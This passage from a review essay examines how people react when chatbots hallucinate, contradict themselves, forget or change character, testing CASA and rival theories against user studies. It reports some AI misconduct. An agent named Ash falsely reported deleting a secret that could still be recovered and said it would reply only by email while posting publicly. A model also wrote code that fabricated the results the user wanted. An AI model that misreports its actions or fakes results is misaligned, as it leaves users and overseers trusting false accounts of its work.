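Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. For instance, they can't infer anything about arithmetic ability from a correct answer about a television sitcom. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained to predict people's judgements estimated the average chance of a change at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

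They also give an example of how these guesses go wrong. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly decides that A is good only for arithmetic. She sees B solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can do anything easier, and gives it all three kinds of question.

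If she has ten questions of each kind, A answers 10 and gets them all right, while B answers 30 and gets 20 right. B can do everything A can and more, but a third of its answers are wrong. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts *c* points, A scores 10 and B scores 20 − 10*c*. She is therefore better off with the weaker model whenever *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps.

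Her assumption would have been sensible with a person, since almost anyone who can do multivariable calculus learned single-variable calculus first. Models don't have to learn in that order. One model in the study correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested are now well out of date, but a better model can still mislead people if it still has gaps where a person wouldn't.

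This looks like a good example of CASA, with people applying a rule about humans to a machine that it doesn't fit. But Vafa and colleagues asked only about language models, so we can't tell whether people would have made the same guesses about a human. We also make such guesses about things that aren't social, as when someone who has seen a car climb a steep hill expects it to manage a gentle one.

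### Forgetting what the user said

Researchers have studied forgetting much less than hallucination, and the complaints from the Move 78 workshop are the main evidence of how people react to forgetting.

Two of the scenarios in Li's survey resemble context loss. In one, someone asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. In the other, a student on a writing course asks for a description of a male doctor and keeps getting a female one despite repeated corrections. Respondents judged how likely these failures were, not how people would feel about them.

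Li and colleagues classify the recipe as a failure of common sense rather than of memory. The cook can't tell whether the chatbot forgot the allergy or remembered it but failed to connect it with the cereal. Forgetting would look like carelessness and missing the connection would look like ignorance, so she doesn't know how much to blame the chatbot. Forgetting can also go unnoticed, as it would here if the cook didn't know what was in the cereal.

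People can also object when a chatbot remembers. In another of Li's scenarios, a user asks for ideas for a long weekend, and Waso suggests a trip because the user hasn't been on one for months. This is true, but the user hasn't mentioned it recently. The remark would probably seem thoughtful from a friend, but it may feel like surveillance from a chatbot. Li and colleagues class it as a problem with how the system collects and uses data. If users do find it creepy, they aren't simply treating the chatbot as they would a friend.

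Better memory also won't prevent every failure that looks like forgetting. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six AI agents, language models that can take actions such as sending email and running programs. The agents could store long-term memories in files. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, often trying to make them fail. One agent, Ash, wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. Ash also wrote that it would reply only by email while posting the reply in a public channel.

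Shapira and colleagues call these "failures of social coherence", meaning that an agent doesn't maintain a consistent picture of itself, other people and the situation over time. They recorded the agents' behavior rather than ordinary users' reactions. But the term covers more than memory problems. A colleague who remembered everything would still be hard to work with if he repeatedly said he was leaving a meeting and then stayed.

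Some of these failures are also invisible to the user. Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that could still be recovered. A user who believed the report would have had no reason to complain until the secret came out.

### When a familiar character changes

An update can change a chatbot's manner so much that it seems like a different person. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users complained that theirs had turned cold. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Both changes led some people to say they were grieving.

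These reactions come from real use, and reactions this strong would be hard to produce in a laboratory. However, the people who complained in public were probably the ones who minded most. Their complaints show that a change in an AI's character can cause grief, but not how often it does. Other users may have preferred the new version or noticed nothing.

CASA helps explain how people can grieve for software, because it doesn't require them to believe that a companion chatbot is a person. But it's hard to call this grief mindless, because people who mourn a chatbot know what they are doing and say so, sometimes for weeks.

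CASA also does little to explain which individual people think they are responding to. In the original politeness experiment, students treated two identical computers as separate parties because they were separate machines. After the Replika update, the app and the companion's name stayed the same, yet some users felt they were dealing with someone else. For them, the companion's identity depended on its character rather than on the machine or the name. Most of the social cues CASA relies on remained, so the theory can explain why people kept responding socially, but not why the new version couldn't replace the old one.

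CASA also has difficulty accounting for shared history. Suppose one person has used an AI companion for two days and another for two years, and both see the same update. They get the same cues, so CASA gives no reason to expect different reactions. If the second person grieves much more, as seems likely, the relationship must explain part of the difference.

Users' grief may also be disappointment with a product. People get upset when a manufacturer discontinues their favourite perfume, and some Replika users had lost a feature they were paying for. Some ChatGPT users had built working routines around the old model. Researchers could test this explanation by changing a chatbot's manner for one group and its abilities for another. If only the first group described the change as losing someone, disappointment with a product would be a poor explanation. On the present evidence, grief is compatible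 with CASA, but the theory would not have predicted it.

### Which failures do people complain about?

None of these studies compared hallucination, contradiction and forgetting directly, so we can't rank them by how much they reduce trust. The evidence for each also comes from different sources.

| Failure | What gives it away | Main evidence on reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Knowledge of the subject, or a check | Staged errors, and surveys about remembered use |
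| Contradiction | Seeing both answers | Staged inconsistency, in some cases only of style |
| Forgetting | Remembering what one told the chatbot | Complaints from one staged workshop |
| Changed character | Familiarity with the old one | Public complaints from real use |

Complaints are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Suppose a chatbot invents ten facts and forgets one instruction in a month, and its user notices the forgotten instruction but only one of the invented facts. She may think the two failures are equally common. This could be one reason the people in the Move 78 workshop complained more about the chatbot's memory than about false information.

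It also means trust can fall while a chatbot improves. If an update halves the number of hallucinations but adds source links that make users three times as likely to spot each one, users will notice 50 per cent more hallucinations than before.

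## Which explanations fit the reactions better?

People who catch a chatbot in an error may scold it, check its next answer, stop trusting it or carry on as before. CASA explains the scolding fairly well. It explains less well why a regular user calmly rewords the request, or why people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person who makes larger mistakes. Researchers have revised the theory and proposed rivals, but few of these deal directly with hallucination, contradiction and forgetting, so we mostly have to infer what they predict.

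### Scripts learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues keep CASA's idea that people follow scripts mindlessly, but add that people may also learn scripts from their experience with machines. In the early 1990s, most people had never conversed with a machine, so they had only human scripts to follow. Many have since spent years using voice assistants and chatbots and learned how those interactions go, so they may now follow machine scripts just as mindlessly.

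*Flexibility in Chatbot Identity Perception* (Göldi, 2024) gives the example of ordering a pizza from a chatbot. Customers learn to type "Pizza Order Address" followed by the street, although nobody would speak to a waiter like that.

Gambino and colleagues think people need such scripts partly because machines don't meet the expectations people bring from human conversation. A new user may feel ignored when a chatbot forgets a guest's nut allergy, but an experienced one has learned to mention it twice. If this is right, people should get calmer with experience, even if the chatbot fails just as often.

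Studies in which people used a machine for weeks or months show that their responses change. In one, people came to trust a smartphone assistant and see it as a partner only over two months. In another, children responded less and less socially to robots, which Gambino and colleagues attribute to the robots not living up to the children's expectations. Gambino and colleagues also infer that the new responses are mindless because they are systematic. That doesn't follow, because people can respond systematically while paying full attention, as an accountant might when checking every invoice in the same way.

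They recommended open-ended research, since an experiment that compares machines with people is a poor way to discover scripts that nobody has described yet. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, although they weren't looking for scripts. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for an hour each about how they keep using language models that they don't fully trust. All but one of the students used the models, and 35 described hallucination as a risk. The table shows some of the ways the students dealt with failures.

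| What the students did | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Reworded a request and tried again | 32 |
| Checked an answer somewhere other than a language model | 31 |
| Stopped using the model for a particular task | 22 |
| Compared answers from different models | 12 |
| Broke a task into smaller pieces | 5 |

Checking and restating are both common. Viana and colleagues don't list starting a new conversation as a strategy for when the old one has gone wrong, perhaps because it takes one click and people don't think to mention it. The closest strategy is giving up. One student stopped asking models for research papers because sorting through the fake ones took as long as finding real ones.

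Another student's story shows how a script might form when a fix for a failure becomes routine. The student listed the ingredients in the kitchen and asked for a recipe that used only those. Three times in a row, the model suggested a recipe that required buying more ingredients. The student started writing more specific requests, was sometimes rude, and after a while "got the hang of it".

It's harder to tell whether anyone follows these routines mindlessly. People can only tell an interviewer what they have noticed themselves doing, so interviews are bound to turn up the deliberate routines. Some of the changes were clearly deliberate. One student had let ChatGPT write most of the code for a statistical analysis without checking it, until a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The model had added a function that generated the results the student wanted. After this and another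 failure, the student went back to manuals and online forums and kept the model as a last resort.

Viana and colleagues describe a cycle that starts when a failure reveals a risk. The user takes some precaution, then finds a reason to live with the remaining risk until a new failure starts the cycle again. Later rounds often go faster because people reuse their earlier precautions. We would roughly expect this if people were forming scripts, but the scripts never seem to settle completely.

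A distracting task would be a better test than an interview. Experienced users could look up legal cases with a chatbot while remembering a string of digits. They should keep checking citations if checking has become a mindless script, but check less if it takes thought. Checking less would suggest that experienced users apply what they know only when they have time to think. This result seems more likely for most people, given how few users in the survey by Warren and colleagues said they always checked.

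### Stronger and weaker cues

Nass and Moon left open how many social cues a machine needs and when people respond to it mindlessly. Lombard and Xu address both questions in their extension of CASA, called "Media Are Social Actors", in which the quality of the cues matters more than the number. They count a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, any one of which is enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. Size, movement, a machine-sounding voice and language are secondary cues, and none is enough alone.

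They also stop treating mindlessness and anthropomorphism as competing explanations. A machine with many strong cues should prompt "mindless anthropomorphism", which people can hardly help. If people respond socially to something with few or weak cues, they are probably doing it on purpose, like a driver who names a car. An earlier paper, *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010), reports two experiments that give one reason to keep both explanations. Adding a cartoon character made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy, but it didn't make the computer's flattery more effective. If people responded to flattery because they saw something human in the machine, the character should have strengthened the effect.

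A text chatbot has no face or voice, so on this account people's social response to it should be fairly weak and easy to lose. Lombard and Xu add that when people expect too much of a technology, each disappointment reminds them what it really is. A lawyer who expects too much of her chatbot should therefore stop treating it as a colleague once she discovers an invented case. If the chatbot had read the case aloud in a human voice, her social response should have been more automatic and more likely to survive the discovery. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answers in text and in speech.

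The low ranking of language is hard to accept, though. Lombard and Xu illustrate it with a water bottle, which may get a slightly more social reaction if its label reads "drink me" instead of "drink it". But a bottle can't answer questions, and people in the Fast Friends trials felt close to a language model through text alone. Lombard and Xu accept that responsiveness may be enough to trigger a social response, but they class it as a "social signal", an impression that people form from several cues. We therefore get opposite predictions about how well the social response to a text chatbot will persist after an error, depending on whether we look at the chatbot's language, which counts as weak, or its responsiveness, which counts as strong.

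Their definition of "social" is a bigger problem. They argue that even using a hammer is subtly social, because people and tools depend on each other to get something done. They also argue that treating machines differently from humans wouldn't refute the theory, since we treat children, strangers and friends differently too. If all of this counts as social, every reaction to a chatbot's error would too. The ranking of cues is worth testing, but researchers would need a narrower definition to test it.

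### A person or a machine, as it suits

Göldi suggests that people could choose how to see a chatbot, which they know is a machine but experience as a person. They could enjoy a compliment as if it came from a person, then dismiss the chatbot as software when the compliments become hard to believe. This would protect them from excessive praise, which can backfire. People tend to reject feedback that clashes with their opinion of themselves, and being told they are wonderful can remind them of their flaws.

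To test this, Göldi, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, had 145 people discuss their personal goals with a chatbot that flattered them extravagantly. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes and included at least 14 pairs of messages. The chatbot reminded one group that they experienced it as a person and another that it was only a machine. It told the rest that both were true and that they could choose either view. Göldi predicted that this last group would enjoy the conversation most.

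Enjoyment hardly differed between the groups (*p* = 0.98). But the reminder also didn't strengthen people's belief that they could switch, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether switching works. In the group that heard about switching, people who believed in it more enjoyed the conversation more (*p* = 0.029 or 0.047, depending on the analysis). Göldi found no such link in the other groups and concluded that the reminder helps only people who already believe they can switch. That may be right, but with about 48 people in each group, a link can easily be significant in one group and not in another by chance.

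The participants' comments are more useful for understanding errors. People who had heard that the chatbot was a machine tended to explain its behaviour in technical terms. Those who had heard that it was like a person noticed its human qualities but criticised its flattery as disingenuous. Much the same compliments could apparently look like programming or like insincerity. An invented legal case might likewise look like a glitch to someone who thinks of the chatbot as software and like a lie to someone who thinks of it as a colleague. This would help CASA predict which script people will choose, though Göldi's chatbot flattered people and didn't invent anything.

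Viana and colleagues found many signs of both views. The student with the recipe called the model "just a mathematical framework" that can't be trusted, but also thanked it and referred to it as "he". Another student, annoyed by repeated coding errors, told the model to stop, then explained to the interviewer that it isn't human or conscious. Viana and colleagues recorded this kind of switching in 20 of the 36 interviews. They argue that it challenges CASA because people actively change how they see the model instead of simply responding to it socially.

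The second student's account doesn't support this very well. "Sometimes you still get into that frustration" sounds more like an involuntary reaction than a strategy. Reeves and Nass also described a social reaction followed by a correction in 1996. Some framing was certainly deliberate. One student compared ChatGPT to a calculator when defending its use to a sceptical thesis committee, but this is evidence of how people justify a tool to others, who may never see how they talk to it.

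The count of 20 is also less striking than it looks. Viana and colleagues recorded a machine-like view in 28 of the 36 interviews and a human-like view in 25, so at least 28 + 25 − 36 = 17 students must have expressed both. A student can express both views within an hour without alternating between them for a purpose. At least 15 students also kept using language models without any recorded switching, so switching can't be what makes continued use possible, though Viana and colleagues suggest it is.

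The switch can also go in either direction. Göldi's user starts to see a machine when something goes wrong, while the student with the coding errors started talking to the model like a person. Viana and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI as a person can also help, because people forgive human mistakes. Unless researchers specify beforehand which way people will switch, and when, almost any reaction to an error will fit the explanation.

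### What people expect of a machine

CASA is about the rules people bring from human life, but people also have beliefs about machines. The "machine heuristic" is a mental shortcut: people assume a source has the usual qualities of machines once they learn it is a machine. *Machine heuristic* (2024) describes a seven-item questionnaire that measures how strongly people rely on this shortcut. The study identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

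If people apply the heuristic, they should believe an invented fact because they expect computers to be accurate, and lose a lot of trust when they learn that it is false. A contradiction should bother them more than it would from a person, because they expect a rigid machine to give the same answer twice. Forgetting should also seem worse than it would in a person, because most people think of computers as storing information.

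This explanation fits some results that are hard to explain with CASA, such as algorithm aversion and the finding by Jones and colleagues that a poor record counted against a language model more than against human advisers. It could also explain why the video presenting language models as machines made people warier of contradictory answers.

Direct tests of the heuristic support it less. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot, containing either an accurate or an inaccurate claim. Overall, the source made no significant difference. A difference appeared only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, and the researchers found it in an unplanned analysis. People who endorsed the heuristic more also found the source more credible and accurate across the whole sample, including those who had read a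 journalist's tweet. A belief about machines shouldn't make a journalist seem more credible, so the questionnaire may partly measure how trusting people are in general.

Jung and colleagues suggest that people still notice whether a source is human or AI, but that this affects their judgement less and less. If so, the heuristic may be weakening as people get used to AI, or people may no longer think of AI as a typical machine.

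Eun-Ju Lee, who ran the flattery experiments and wrote her doctorate under Nass, noticed that the machine heuristic and CASA contradict each other. She explains why in *Minding the source* (Lin and Chang, 2025), an interview about her work. Suppose a tired reader sees two news summaries, one by a machine and one by a person. According to CASA, he isn't thinking about the source, so he should treat the two alike. But people rely most on mental shortcuts when they aren't thinking hard, so the machine heuristic should make him treat them more differently than an alert reader would.

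Lee proposes that people apply the heuristic only when something doesn't match their expectations and makes them mindful of the source. Until then they respond socially, much as CASA predicts. An invented case would break the lawyer's expectations, remind her that she is using a machine and lead her to judge it as one. This explanation gives a role to the "significant warning" that Reeves and Nass mentioned only in passing, and it predicts when the social response will stop.

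It's less clear how the lawyer reacts next. She remembers that machines are supposed to be accurate just as she finds out that this one isn't. She might judge it more harshly because a machine has no excuse, or decide that it isn't the kind of machine she had in mind. The theory needs to specify which beliefs people fall back on after an error. In the November 2024 interview, Lee said the theory still needed testing. Jung's experiment can't settle the question, because people who don't realise that a tweet is inaccurate have no reason to be surprised by it.

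Sundar, who worked with Nass on whether people respond to the computer or its programmer, has also developed a theory of machine agency, the ability of machines to act autonomously and interact with users. *"Good" and "Bad" Machine Agency in the Context of Human-AI Communication* (Brandtzaeg, You and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to ChatGPT, using examples from news reports between November 2022 and April 2023. The paper distinguishes "good" from "bad" machine agency by criteria such as privacy, transparency, human autonomy and well-being.

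These factors probably explain people's opinion of ChatGPT as a whole better than their reaction to a forgotten allergy. But the theory suggests that their reaction will depend on what the chatbot was doing when it failed. The host can ignore a suggestion for an almond dessert, but if the chatbot orders eight of them without asking, it has also taken a decision away from him. This prediction fits the experiment in which Office users blamed an agent more for failure when it had more autonomy. News reports can illustrate the prediction but can't test it, because journalists choose striking cases.

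### A chatbot with a history

All these accounts could apply to someone's first conversation with a chatbot, but the User-in-Context framework of Fabes and colleagues focuses more on people who have had hundreds of them. It adapts a theory by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who explained children's development through the settings around them, from the family to the wider culture. Fabes and colleagues put the user and the chatbot together at the centre and surround them with layers such as the immediate situation, the company's decisions and public attitudes to AI.

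They argue that CASA's creators developed it for stateless systems and so didn't allow for how a user and a chatbot shape each other. A chatbot with memory can learn a user's preferences from ratings, settings and recurring topics, while the user learns which phrasings work. Eventually the two may settle into a routine, with the same greeting and the same kind of reply, and any departure from it becomes meaningful to the user. An update that a newcomer wouldn't notice can therefore feel like a rupture to someone with an established routine.

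This gives shared history the role it lacks in CASA. It also exposes a weakness in many experiments on errors. A ten-minute session can show how people react to a chatbot they have just started using, but after hundreds of exchanges, even two people in the same experimental group may in effect be using different chatbots.

Fabes and colleagues illustrate the framework with two imaginary users whose chatbots gently question their plans. The first is young, uses AI for research and has had 800 interactions. This user trusts the chatbot more for its honesty. The second, who is older and lonely and has had 80 interactions with a companion chatbot, feels rejected. The example is believable, but the users differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference matters.

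The framework has the same weakness on a larger scale. Fabes and colleagues call it descriptive, not causal, and it doesn't predict whether a long history makes people more or less forgiving. Both seem possible. One wrong answer after hundreds of right ones should hardly change a user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, but a widow may be more hurt when a chatbot forgets her husband's name after two years of use than when a new one does.

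Much of this is compatible with learned scripts. Gambino and colleagues also expected scripts to depend on time and on how far a machine personalises its responses. Learning which phrasings work is a good example of learning a script. Fabes and colleagues add that the chatbot changes as well, so a user's script for one chatbot may no longer work after an update.

### Where the predictions differ

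The table applies each account to the three failures. Most entries are inferences from how each account is supposed to work, and its supporters might dispute some of them.

| Account | Hallucination | Contradiction | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CASA | Blame depends on whether it seems like a lie, a bluff or a mistake | Seems like an unreliable person | Seems like an inattentive person |
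| Learned scripts | Experienced users check and move on | They ask again or look elsewhere | They repeat the important details |
| Ranked cues | Social response weakens after disappointment, especially in text | Same | Same |
| Switching | A lie or a glitch, depending on the user's view at the time | A change of mind or a random result | Carelessness or a technical limit |
| Machine heuristic | Users believe it, then lose trust sharply | Worse than from a person | Worse than from a person |
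| Lee's theory | Social response until the user notices, then beliefs about machines take over | Same | Same |
| User-in-Context | Depends on the user's history with the chatbot | Same, and a break in routine matters more | Worse if the chatbot usually remembers |

Nearly all the accounts are compatible with a loss of trust once people notice a failure, so another study showing that hallucinations reduce trust wouldn't help us choose between them. They can also predict the same behavior for different reasons. A user who mentions the nut allergy again may be following a machine script, or may be doing what he would do with a forgetful friend.

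The explanations differ more clearly on how experience affects people's reactions. If people learn scripts for machines, a failure they have seen many times should bother them less than a new one. The original CASA theory gives no particular reason to expect this, except that people also get used to one another's faults. The evidence is mixed. Most of the students in Viana's study had found ways to work around hallucinations, but the more experienced users in the Move 78 workshop were more frustrated.

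Comparing reactions to chatbots and people helps to isolate the machine heuristic. If a chatbot and a human assistant contradict themselves in the same way, the heuristic predicts that the chatbot will lose more trust, while the simplest version of CASA predicts a similar loss for both. The results from Jones and colleagues favour the heuristic, though their human advisers probably argued less well than the model.

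Reminding people that they are using a machine should also have different effects depending on the explanation. In Lee's theory, an error makes users more aware that they are using a machine, so it should change their view less if they have already been reminded. A user who already switches freely may hardly need the reminder. And if people follow a machine script mindlessly, the reminder should make little difference because they aren't relying on a human script.

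On present evidence, beliefs about machines explain how much trust people lose better than CASA does, and learned scripts best explain what regular users do next. CASA still better explains why people scold AI, thank it and like it to apologize. The accounts are compatible because they mostly explain different parts of the reaction, but anyone who combines them has to say when each applies, or the combination will fit any result. Lee's theory suggests a workable order in which people respond socially until a failure surprises them, then think about the machine. If the same failure keeps happening, they may develop a script for it and stop thinking about it.

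### Is there still room for "neither"?

People who appear to see a chatbot as neither a tool nor a social actor might be switching between the two views. Suppose someone spends half an hour treating a chatbot as software and another half hour arguing with it. If researchers ask her afterwards how much it seemed like a tool and how much like a partner, she may choose the middle of both scales. Her answers would look like evidence for a Quasi-Creature, even though she never saw the chatbot that way. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask her repeatedly during the session.

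Learned scripts leave even less for the idea to explain. Someone who follows a script specific to chatbots, distinct from those for tools and friends, already treats the chatbot as a third kind of thing, but she doesn't have to find that disturbing. People also have separate habits for dealing with dogs, and the fact that a dog is neither a tool nor a colleague gives nobody cognitive whiplash.

The category would be justified if chatbots kept causing a distinctive unease that didn't fade with practice, and if tools and people didn't cause it when they failed in the same way. Viana's cycle, which new failures keep restarting, slightly supports the first condition. But the students complained mostly about fake sources, wasted time and losing their own skills, and explaining those complaints doesn't require a new kind of being.

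A more modest version may be right. *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research* contrasts the media equation with "media evocation", in which machines prompt people to reflect on categories such as human and machine. Someone whose chatbot writes a fine poem and then miscounts a horse's legs may wonder what she is dealing with, without necessarily forming a stable view of it. Wang, Luo and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the mindfulness and mindlessness in media evocation of human–machine communication*, studied an in-car robot called Nomi and likewise concluded that what a machine is to people depends on the relationship and context.

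On this reading, "neither" describes the time after a user's old script has failed and before she has found another. The feeling should be strongest in new users and after unfamiliar failures, fade as people learn what to do, and return when an update makes their habits useless. Manhaes and colleagues expect nearly the reverse, because they think experienced users have more to lose when a chatbot fails. A study that followed the same people from their first week with a chatbot through a major update could show which prediction is right.
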